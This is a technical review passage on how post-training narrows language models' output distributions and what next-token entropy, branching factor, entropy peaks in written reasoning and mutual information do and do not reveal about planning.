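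The RLHF models predicted ordinary text worse than the base models did. They had a higher perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) on nine collections of text, from Wikipedia and news stories to conversations with chat assistants. Training both kinds of model further on each collection did not eliminate the difference.

On their own text, however, the RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, so the training had not narrowed the distribution on all text.

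The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. They restricted the base models' sampling more tightly so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases, but the RLHF models still repeated long ones. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens.

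Li and colleagues lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to align genetic sequences, to see where the repeats fell. They found "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that at least 20% of the answers had at the same point. The spans came in the same order, but the wording between them varied. They suggest that the spans act as an implicit blueprint, like the bullet points of an outline, and keep a long answer coherent.

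They did not test this causally, because they did not intervene on activations. Their evidence consists of sampled texts, probabilities and linear probes, and anchor spans could also appear in a model that represents nothing in advance. Suppose a question about two programming languages has speed and syntax as its obvious topics, and post-training has made one stock sentence very likely at the start of each. Most answers will then contain the same two sentences in the same order, even if the model selects each sentence only when it reaches that point in the text. The counting model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is an extreme case, because its samples share every token. To test for a blueprint, an experimenter would have to suppress an early representation of a later span and check whether the text leading up to that span changes.

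The probe results are also weak evidence that RLHF increases planning. Probes predicted tokens up to three places beyond the next one more accurately for the RLHF version of a Llama 2 model than for the base version, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the RLHF model's text being more predictable. The base model's activations also predicted the RLHF model's later tokens better than the RLHF model's activations predicted the base model's, as one would expect if the difference lies mainly in the text.

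Li and colleagues think that models probably face a trade-off between predicting text and acting, because an agent has to be able to rely on its own future actions, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty of human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It proves that a model's entropy can in theory be reduced without any loss of predictive accuracy, given a tool that can learn to predict the future entropy of a text. But the paper aims to make a model's entropy match its loss on human text, so the proof doesn't show that a model could become as narrow as these RLHF models without losing predictive accuracy.

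In their account, anchor spans result from past rewards. Reward training starts from a base model whose output is highly random, and returning to text that has earned a reward before is less risky than exploring. This explanation does not require a plan, because the spans would arise whether or not the model represents them ahead of time.

### How many next tokens remain likely

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

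B = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_N) / N)

Here H is the entropy, in nats, of a whole text of N tokens. B is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average entropy per step. If the token probabilities at every step were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each step would have an entropy of 1.28 nats, and B would be 3.6.

Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories. It was typically two to five times lower in the post-trained versions than in the base models. At the start of a text, it could be ten times lower, such as 1.2 instead of 12. Post-training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

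The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer. This decline seems to come largely from the model reading more and more of its own text, while post-training lowers the overall level. Yang and colleagues say the decline supports the idea that a model may have a plan to follow, but it also occurs when the prompt is a string of random characters, which gives a model little to plan. In the 2026 version of the paper, they replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued, in both base and post-trained models.

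Models trained to reason at length have an even lower branching factor. On exam questions, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary post-trained Llama models with Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The imitation-trained models had a lower branching factor even when the researchers cut both kinds of text to the same length, and the difference appeared in the first tokens, so text length does not explain it. But the two groups were also trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from writing out the reasoning.

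A low branching factor doesn't guarantee consistent answers. The imitators with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a branching factor of 1.23 at temperature 0.6, but the smaller model's accuracy varied almost twice as much between samples.

Yang and colleagues also take a low branching factor as a sign that a model has committed to a path. When they cut off one model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and had it write new continuations, accuracy dropped sharply. But by the chain rule, a model's own opening followed by a fresh continuation has the same distribution as text written in a single run, so average accuracy should stay the same. Something else must have differed, perhaps the sampling settings or the choice of answers to cut, so the drop is not good evidence of commitment.

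Much of the narrowing happens before training uses any reward. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, before moving on to preference training. In one series of published models, the supervised stage lowered the branching factor on stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each lowered it only to 2.17. The supervised stage does not always have the larger effect. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, it lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%, but with 13 billion parameters the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

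Inserting a few words into a model's text can also lower its entropy without training it. Yang and colleagues had a base model write text, and inserted one word from a small post-trained model whenever the base model's top probability was low. Most of the insertions came early in the text, and they lowered the base model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues infer that base models already have narrow distributions after certain openings, such as "Sure", and that post-training mainly makes those openings more likely. If so, the low entropy reflects the kind of text the model is continuing and doesn't require a new ability to plan.

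### Narrower steps in longer texts

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, object that such comparisons leave out output length. A post-trained model may have fewer options at each token but write more tokens, and the total entropy is the sum over all of them. They therefore propose Canopy Entropy, the expected sum of the entropies at every step until the text ends, counting ending the text as one of the options at each step. They prove that Canopy Entropy equals the joint entropy of the text and its length.

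They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks, from base and post-trained versions of a Qwen3, a Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 3 model. The branching factor fell in all 12 combinations of model and task. Canopy Entropy fell in ten of them, by 27% to 97%. On stories, it rose by 29% in the Gemma model and by 2% in the Qwen model, though the 2% increase is within the margin of error.

The Gemma stories show how this can happen. The average lengths in the table are the total entropy divided by the entropy per token.

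| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 2.08 nats | 0.80 nats |
| Average length | about 330 tokens | about 1,120 tokens |
| Total entropy | 692 nats | 892 nats |

After post-training, the branching factor fell from 8.68 to 2.16, so the model had fewer options at each step, but the effective number of possible stories rose. The drop in branching factor therefore does not show that the model had settled on a few stories.

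In most of the base models, longer answers had less entropy per token. Post-training weakened or reversed this tendency in 11 of the 12 combinations. It also made the association between entropy per token and differences in meaning between answers nearly three times as strong. Cheng and colleagues call their framework descriptive and leave the mechanism to future research.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

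Supervised fine-tuning narrows a distribution when the example answers resemble one another. Training for reward has an additional effect that follows from its mathematics.

Suppose a base model gives each option *a* a probability p₀(a), and let Q(a) be the reward it can expect later if it picks that option. Maximising the expected reward alone would put all the probability on the best option. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for leaving the base model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

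Σ p(a) Q(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / p₀(a))

where β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a standard method for maximising under a constraint:

1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ p(a) − 1), where λ is a constant to determine later.
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(a) is zero, which gives Q(a) − β(ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.
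3. Rearranging gives ln p(a) = ln p₀(a) + Q(a)/β + c, where *c* is the same for every option.
4. Exponentiating gives p(a) = p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The trained probability p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β). Training multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the expected reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula from the Boltzmann distribution in physics through control theory, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

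For a single token in a longer text, Q depends on how the model writes the rest. If the rest of the model's behaviour stays fixed, Q is the average reward of the texts that continue from that token. When training changes the whole model, Q becomes the trained model's expected reward minus the penalties it incurs at later tokens. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows that the formula still holds at every step with this adjusted value.

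### An example without look-ahead

Suppose four options have base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the third leads to a reward, with Q = 1, and β is 0.25. Before rescaling, training therefore multiplies the third probability by exp(1 / 0.25), or about 54.6, and leaves the others unchanged.

| Option | Base probability | Q | Before rescaling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.034 |
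| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 10.92 | 0.932 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

The entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.46 bits. The reward may depend on text that comes much later, but the model doesn't have to represent any of that text when it chooses an option. During training, the model writes many complete texts, a reward function scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of options that led to high scores. After training, a stored table of the four new probabilities would produce the same output.

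How far the entropy falls depends heavily on β. With the same rewards, the entropy would be 1.81 bits for β = 1 and 0.003 bits for β = 0.1. Developers choose β, so two models with the same ability to plan could have very different entropies.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every option with nonzero probability in the base model still has nonzero probability after training. The two results are compatible because that remaining probability can be very small. For β = 0.1, the three unrewarded options in the example have a combined probability of about 0.02%.

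Training for reward can lower entropy even in models that cannot plan ahead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on eight randomly generated bigram models, in which the probability of a token depends only on the token before it, so the models cannot store a plan for later tokens. The reward depended only on whether an output was valid. Before training, the share of valid outputs ranged from 25% to 42% across the models. With training, that share approached 100% and the entropy fell towards zero for all eight.

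Training for reward can also raise entropy. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.97 for the first option and 0.01 for each of the others, and one of the unlikely options has Q = 1. With β = 0.25, its probability rises to 0.36 and the first option's falls to 0.63, so entropy increases from 0.24 to 1.04 bits. Reward training usually lowers a language model's entropy because the base model spreads probability over many options and only some of them earn a high reward.

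### Reading probabilities as values

Probabilities from reward training do contain information about the future. Rearranging the formula gives

Q(a) = β ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every option, so the difference in the other term between two options equals the difference in their expected rewards. In the example, the other term is 0.25 × ln(0.932 / 0.2) = 0.38 for the third option and 0.25 × ln(0.034 / 0.4) = −0.62 for the first. These differ by 1, as the expected rewards do. This calculation needs the probabilities from both models, because options with the same expected reward can have different probabilities after training. The first option is still four times as likely as the fourth, although neither leads to any reward.

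Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) build a general theory on this relationship in *From r to Q*. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total future reward that an action leads to, and they show that a language model's scores can be treated as Q-values for tokens. These Q-values also include the base model's contribution, β ln p₀(a), so a softmax with temperature β turns them directly into the model's probabilities.

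They illustrate this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a 38k job offer for an entry-level position, they altered a correct summary to mention 250k and a management position, then calculated β ln(p / p₀) for each token. The values changed mainly at the two errors, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. The model had evidently learned which words make a summary worse. They present this single example as qualitative evidence.

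The theory is not evidence of planning, because it applies to every language model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any model's scores are the optimal Q-values for some reward. Their result covers even the stored table of articles and the counting model that only adds two. Like the theorem of Blondel and colleagues, the proof shows which numbers correspond to each other, but not how a network computes them.

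Researchers can also train a model's scores directly to be Q-values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) does this for finding paths through a network of points, rewarding the model for reaching the target and penalizing it for stepping to a point not linked to the current one. The scores then estimate future reward, but the model could still have learned from experience which step is worth taking, without tracing the rest of the path each time.

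Rafailov and colleagues also found that searching outside the network still helps. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one and retains the most likely results. With five partial texts instead of one, their DPO models' summaries beat the reference summaries 10% to 15% more often, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse. So even if the probabilities contain information about later reward, picking the most likely token at each step does not give the same result as beam search.

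### Foresight from training and planning at run time

A model can therefore act with foresight either because training has stored the results of looking ahead or because the model looks ahead when it runs. Du and colleagues describe a way to turn the second kind of foresight into the first. Developers could build a slow model that scores complete texts, then train an ordinary next-token model to imitate it. Du and colleagues call this compiling "system 2" into "system 1", after the psychological terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. The next-token model would choose words that suit the ending without necessarily representing the ending beforehand.

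Suppose a customer-service model always starts by asking for an order number, because conversations that began this way earned more reward in training. It may represent the refund form it will have to fill in later and ask for the number because the form requires it. Or a customer's complaint may make the question likely without the model representing the form. As with the choice between "a" and "an", the probabilities and the entropy could be identical in both cases, so distinguishing them would take an intervention.

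Maar and colleagues suggest, with reference to Li and colleagues' work on blueprints, that typical post-training may also increase planning at run time. They found that their measures of planning rose with both instruction tuning and model size. Instruction-tuned models rhymed more reliably than base models, and steering them towards a rhyme generally changed the words before it more. When either of two nouns could answer a question, steering towards one of them also had a stronger effect in the tuned models.

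These measures are better evidence than entropy because most of them involve changing activations. But they also rise with general rhyming ability, so tuned models may score higher partly because they try to rhyme more often. Narrower distributions could raise some scores too. In the regeneration test, where a model completes its own line with no rhyme to match, a base model might give "trick" a probability of 0.4 based on the rest of the line, while a tuned model might give it 0.8. The tuned model would then score twice as high, even if both lines lead up to the rhyme equally well.

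The pattern also doesn't hold for every task, since Hanna and Ameisen's base models were slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing "an". A fairer comparison would adjust the temperature until a base model and its tuned version had the same entropy per token, then repeat the planning tests on both.

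## What entropy peaks in written reasoning mark

Average entropy over a text doesn't show how much entropy varies from token to token. When a model reasons in writing, entropy is low at most tokens and high at a minority, and researchers often call the high-entropy positions forks or decision points. The choice of token at some of these positions affects whether the final answer is right. But entropy can also be high because two wordings that lead to the same conclusion are both likely, or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and the entropy can be identical in all three cases.

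### Where the entropy is

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions in its reasoning. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of them, so one token had over 99.8% of the probability. Only 20% of positions exceeded 0.672 nats, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693).

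*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

Wang and colleagues took every token that occurred more than 100 times and averaged the entropy of the distributions it was sampled from, to see what the uncertain positions have in common. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose" had the highest averages. Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. A high average for "wait" means that the model was unsure what to write when it wrote "wait", but it is not direct evidence about what follows the word.

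This list ranks words but doesn't show how many of the uncertain positions they fill. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) provides that count for a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that imitates DeepSeek-R1 and was solving school maths problems. The paper defines "scaffolding" as 71 connectives and similar words, plus punctuation and formatting. Scaffolding made up 32% of the tokens written at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The model gave scaffolding an average probability of 28% over all positions, so it was only slightly more common at the peaks. Connectives alone may be more concentrated there, because the count includes punctuation, which is often predictable. Even so, most of this model's peaks were at other words.

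### Why they are called forks

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions "forking tokens" because they see them as places where the reasoning can branch. They tested this by setting one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

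Much of this follows from the arithmetic of temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at one position, and 0.6 and 0.4 at another. Here is what temperature does to them:

| Temperature | Nearly certain position | Uncertain position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

If the unlikely token at the first position is a wrong digit, a temperature of 2 makes that mistake nine times as common, and a long solution contains thousands of such positions. A temperature of 0.5 hardly changes the first position, so it can't do much harm there. The experiment shows that the model benefits from some randomness at the peaks, but not that the options there lead to different lines of thought.

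The better-known result comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer. This training normally makes every token in a correct solution more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely. Wang and colleagues updated the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

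| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

In the smallest of these models, training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse.

Nearly certain tokens contribute little to training, whatever part they play in the reasoning. When the optimiser reinforces a sampled token with probability *p*, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. That factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.5 for one with probability 0.5. Their small contribution doesn't explain why leaving these tokens out helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserved exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher when training used 20% of the tokens than when it used 10%, 50% or all of them.

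The evidence from other model families is limited. Llama 3.1 8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune it on solutions from a Qwen model before reinforcement learning could work. The version trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy still scored higher, but both versions scored so low that the researchers find the result less convincing.

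Most of the entropy peaks were present before reinforcement learning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions with high entropy after training also had high entropy in the base model. Base models learn from human text, where many different words can start a sentence, so some of these peaks would exist even in a model that never reasoned.

### The same entropy for different choices

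Suppose a model has written "x = 12" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible next tokens. In each row of this invented example, the entropy is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, which is just high enough for the next token to count as a forking token.

| Next token | Chance of a correct final answer after each |
|---|---|
| "So" or "Thus" | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| "So" or "Wait" | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| "7" or "8", the last digit of a product the model can't work out | 0.9 and 0.05 |

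An entropy peak can mark a trivial choice or an important one. Choosing between "So" and "Thus" doesn't change the meaning, but choosing "Wait" makes the model check its work. The choice of digit matters even more, but the model has no basis for it. Similarly, a model that can't trace the path in the star-shaped graph gives each of three neighbours a probability of one third.

Finishing the text many times from each option would distinguish "Thus" from "Wait", because only "Wait" changes the outcome. It would not distinguish "Wait" from the digits, because an informed choice and a blind guess can both change the outcome.

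Guan and colleagues treat clusters of entropy peaks as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. In their example, a model finds the right answer to a geometry problem, makes a small mistake while checking it, and then writes "Wait" and "But" again and again without making progress. Their program divides the average entropy of the most recent tokens by the average over the reasoning so far. When the ratio gets too high, it stops the reasoning and makes the model answer. They report larger gains in accuracy than earlier methods for stopping early achieved.

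Wang and colleagues improve a model by concentrating training on the peaks, while Guan and colleagues improve one by stopping it when the peaks occur close together. These results are compatible, since a model may catch a mistake with one "Wait" but is probably stuck by the twentieth. The same word with the same entropy can therefore appear when the reasoning is going well or badly.

### Scaffolding, routing and content

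Papamichalis and Ruane separate part of this mixture mathematically. If *s* is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy at one position is

H = H(s) + s × H(scaffolding) + (1 − s) × H(content)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token is scaffolding, such as a connective, or content. The second is the uncertainty about which scaffolding token it will be, and the third is the uncertainty about which content token. This is the chain rule applied within a single step, as if the model first picked the kind of token and then the token itself. The equation holds for any division of the vocabulary into two groups.

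An exact example has two positions, one at the boundary between two thoughts and the other in the middle of a calculation. All values are in nats.

| | Boundary | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding or content? | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Which scaffolding, times *s* | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Which content, times 1 − *s* | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Total entropy | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Content entropy on its own | 0.08 | 1.34 |

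At the boundary, the next token is equally likely to be a connective or content. The choice of connective is about as uncertain as an even choice among five, but if the next token is content, one option is almost certain. In the middle of the calculation, a connective is very unlikely, and the choice of content is nearly as uncertain as an even choice among four. A method that picks the position with the highest total entropy chooses the boundary, even though content entropy is 16 times lower there than in the middle of the calculation.

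Let δ be the difference in content entropy between the two positions and γ the difference in everything else, so that total entropy differs by δ + γ. Their theorem is that total entropy and content entropy rank the two positions in opposite orders exactly when δ and δ + γ have opposite signs. Here δ is −1.26 and γ is 1.35, so the total difference is 0.09. The rankings still disagree if the probabilities change slightly. One can even construct a text in which the top 20% of positions by total entropy and the top 20% by content entropy don't overlap.

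Real models are less extreme. When the small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved school maths problems, content accounted for 62% of its entropy. The scaffolding terms outweighed the content term at 35% of the high-entropy positions. Of the top 20% of positions by total entropy, 57% were also in the top 20% by content entropy.

How often scaffolding outweighs content also varies between models. On the same human-written solutions, the scaffolding terms outweighed content at 21% of the high-entropy positions for a general Qwen2.5 base model, 28% for a version trained on more mathematics, and 41% for the imitator of DeepSeek-R1. The figure was at most 3% for GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

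All these models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. The figures also depend heavily on the list of scaffolding words. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words to the list, such as articles and pronouns, the 57% overlap fell to 34%.

Scaffolding can affect the answer, because a connective may determine the content after it. Content entropy can miss this effect, since it covers only what the model would write if content came next. Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate this "routing" with a model that writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers *a* after "Wait" and *b* after "So". Content entropy contributes nothing at either step, yet both answers are equally likely, because the choice of connective determines the answer. If the answer had the same probabilities after either word, that choice would add nothing to the variety of answers.

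In a measurement of routing in the imitator of DeepSeek-R1, the connective carried 0.81 nats (1.16 bits) of information about the first content token after it, so connectives are not interchangeable. Some of that information must be grammatical, since different words follow "because" and "let", and with the shorter list even "the" and "we" count as content. The measurement shows that the connective affects the next content word, which is much weaker than showing that it affects the answer.

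### Whether the peaks hold the reasoning

If high-entropy tokens carry the reasoning, a model should be able to answer from them alone. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026) points out that published methods for shortening reasoning contradict each other. Some discard the low-entropy parts and others the high-entropy parts, yet researchers have reported success with both. Few compared their results with deleting text at random.

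Candussio and colleagues tested six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. They kept part of each model's reasoning, deleted the rest and made the model answer immediately. When they kept whole sentences, choosing them by high or low entropy did not reliably work better than choosing them at random. On AIME problems and logic puzzles, keeping high-entropy sentences did worse on average than keeping random ones in all six models, though the difference on the puzzles was sometimes negligible.

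Selecting single tokens gave a different result at first. Keeping the tokens with the lowest entropy beat keeping random ones on mathematics, but not on other subjects. The researchers suspected that digits caused the advantage on mathematics, because a model about to write a digit has only ten to choose from, so its entropy is often low. Digits also contain much of what matters in a calculation.

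A string of bare digits is hard to read, so they also tried restoring the activations that the kept tokens had in the full text. The table shows the average share of the reasoning that the models needed to keep 90% of their accuracy on AIME problems.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | never reached 90% | 70% |
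| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |
| Numbers | never reached 90% | 9% |

Without the numbers, low-entropy tokens did much worse than random ones, so their advantage came from the numbers, not low entropy. Attention had already moved information from the surrounding text into the original activations at the digits, so the 9% doesn't mean that the other tokens were useless when the model first wrote them.

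Papamichalis and Ruane found a further problem with such tests. In their experiment, keeping the half of the tokens with the highest total entropy gave 20% accuracy, and ranking by content entropy instead gave 52%. But keeping a random unbroken half of the text gave 62%, partly because models often state the answer before the end of their reasoning, so the shortened text may still contain it. After the researchers deleted these statements and the last sentence, no method of scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken block.

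High-entropy tokens are therefore a poor summary of the reasoning, but they could still have been forks. For example, "Wait" might lead a model to correct 408 to 418. Once the model has written 418, a reader no longer needs "Wait" to reach the answer, even if the model would never have made the correction without it. These tests measure what a reader needs in order to answer, so they can miss a token's effect on what the model wrote next.

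### When falling entropy means progress

Several methods rely on the drop in entropy after a peak instead of the peak itself. They treat falling entropy as a sign that the model is getting closer to the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues proved that it need not be. They propose a condition for this inference, the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption, which requires that the probability of the correct answer rise on average across the steps that make a model more certain of its final answer. A single such step may still lower that probability.

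This assumption concerns entropy over final answers, which can stay high even when every next token is nearly certain. To estimate it, the researchers stopped the reasoning at several points and had the model finish it repeatedly from each one. They then correlated this entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more likely as the model becomes more certain, while a negative one means that the model tends to become more certain of a wrong answer. The table shows results for some of their 16 models on school maths (GSM8K) and harder competition algebra (MATH).

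| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Imitator of DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually strengthened the correlation, and a separate fine-tuning experiment had the same effect. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues explain that pretraining rewards predictable text whether or not it is correct, while later training links the reasoning to correct answers. However, the Qwen base models already had strong positive correlations on school maths, so a strong correlation does not always require post-training.

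The researchers attribute the failures on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities. That is plausible for the small base models but less so for the imitator of DeepSeek-R1, since Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which is much weaker at mathematics, had a correlation of 0.21 after instruction tuning. They say they did not test the assumption directly because that would require estimating the gains at every step. Anyone using falling entropy as a sign of progress has to check that it works for each model and kind of problem.

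### A place to intervene

Peaks are more useful for finding where a different token could change the result. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. In the base model's solutions to competition problems, the trained version preferred a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions. Its choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and was most often the second. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher where the two models disagreed than where they agreed.

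The base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly when its token was replaced with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This is unsurprising, because both models always took their most likely token, so the replacements reproduced the trained model's text. The more informative result is that few replacements were needed.

Inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20 at the same positions gave no improvement and often made results worse. This shows that the choice of token matters, but the control is weak because many of those 20 tokens would be mistakes. A better control would always insert the base model's second most likely token, since the trained model usually picks that one.

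In another test, the researchers used entropy to choose the positions, inserting the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2. This affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's in one pair, came close in another and clearly improved on the base model's in the other two. The base model's entropy was therefore a good guide to where to intervene, but not to which token to insert, which still came from the trained model.

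Akgül and colleagues then used the peaks to train base models without reinforcement learning. They had a model attempt each problem several times, then trained it at the high-entropy positions to make tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. This matched or exceeded the results of reinforcement learning at a small fraction of the cost.

None of this requires the model to compare possible continuations, because training for reward can make "Wait" more likely than "So" even in a model that can't look ahead. An entropy peak is a good place to look for such a comparison, but finding one would require intervening on the model's activations.

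## Measuring information about the future

Next-token entropy measures uncertainty about only the next token, whereas a plan concerns text further on. Two other measures can cover that later text. Mutual information is how much one thing, such as the text so far or an early activation, reveals about another, such as the text to come. Outcome entropy is the uncertainty about how a text will end, for example about its final answer. Both are more relevant to planning than next-token entropy is, but a process that plans nothing can also reveal a lot about its own future or always end the same way.

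### A coin and an alternation

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ (p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

Each flip of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. Earlier flips don't help predict later ones, so the past and the future share no information.

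If a sequence strictly alternates A and B and is equally likely to start with either letter, there are two possible sequences and the entropy is 1 bit. The first letter determines the rest, so it reduces the entropy of the rest from 1 bit to 0 and therefore carries 1 bit of information about everything that follows. The sum gives the same result. Each first letter occurs with its continuation with probability ½, where independence would give ¼, so the mutual information is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

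| Process | Entropy of the next symbol | What the past reveals about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| A and B in alternation | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A repeating cycle of eight symbols | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The two coins are examples from *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. For any repeating cycle, *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) gives the information as log₂ of the cycle's length. A reader needs this much information to find their place in the cycle, and *Synchronizing to Periodicity* calls it phase information.

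Uncertainty about the next token and information about later ones are thus separate quantities, and neither proves planning. A program can alternate between two letters forever by remembering only the last one it wrote, much as the counting model only adds two. Conversely, someone could flip a coin a hundred times in private, write down the results and read them out. Every result would be fixed before the reading began, but a listener would measure 1 bit of entropy at each step and find no connection between past and future results.

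A language model without hidden reasoning has no such private list, so its activations can contain at most as much information about the future as the text does. Experimenters can measure how much the activations contain.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Some information about the future makes no difference to the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, which is also 0 or 1. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point and sees two digits:

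| Digits seen | Position in the cycle | Next digit | Digit after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random digit is next | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 for certain |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 with probability ¾ |

The ¾ comes from averaging the two positions. If the fixed 0 is next, a 1 must follow it, and if the fixed 1 is next, a random digit follows. The next digit has 1 bit of entropy in both rows, but the digit after it has 0 bits in the first row and 0.81 in the second.

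A reader's belief state is the set of probabilities the reader assigns to the possible positions, given the text so far. A predictor that ignored the difference between these two rows would predict the next digit just as well, but the digit after it less well. Training can therefore reward a model for keeping the distinction, as it does with pre-caching.

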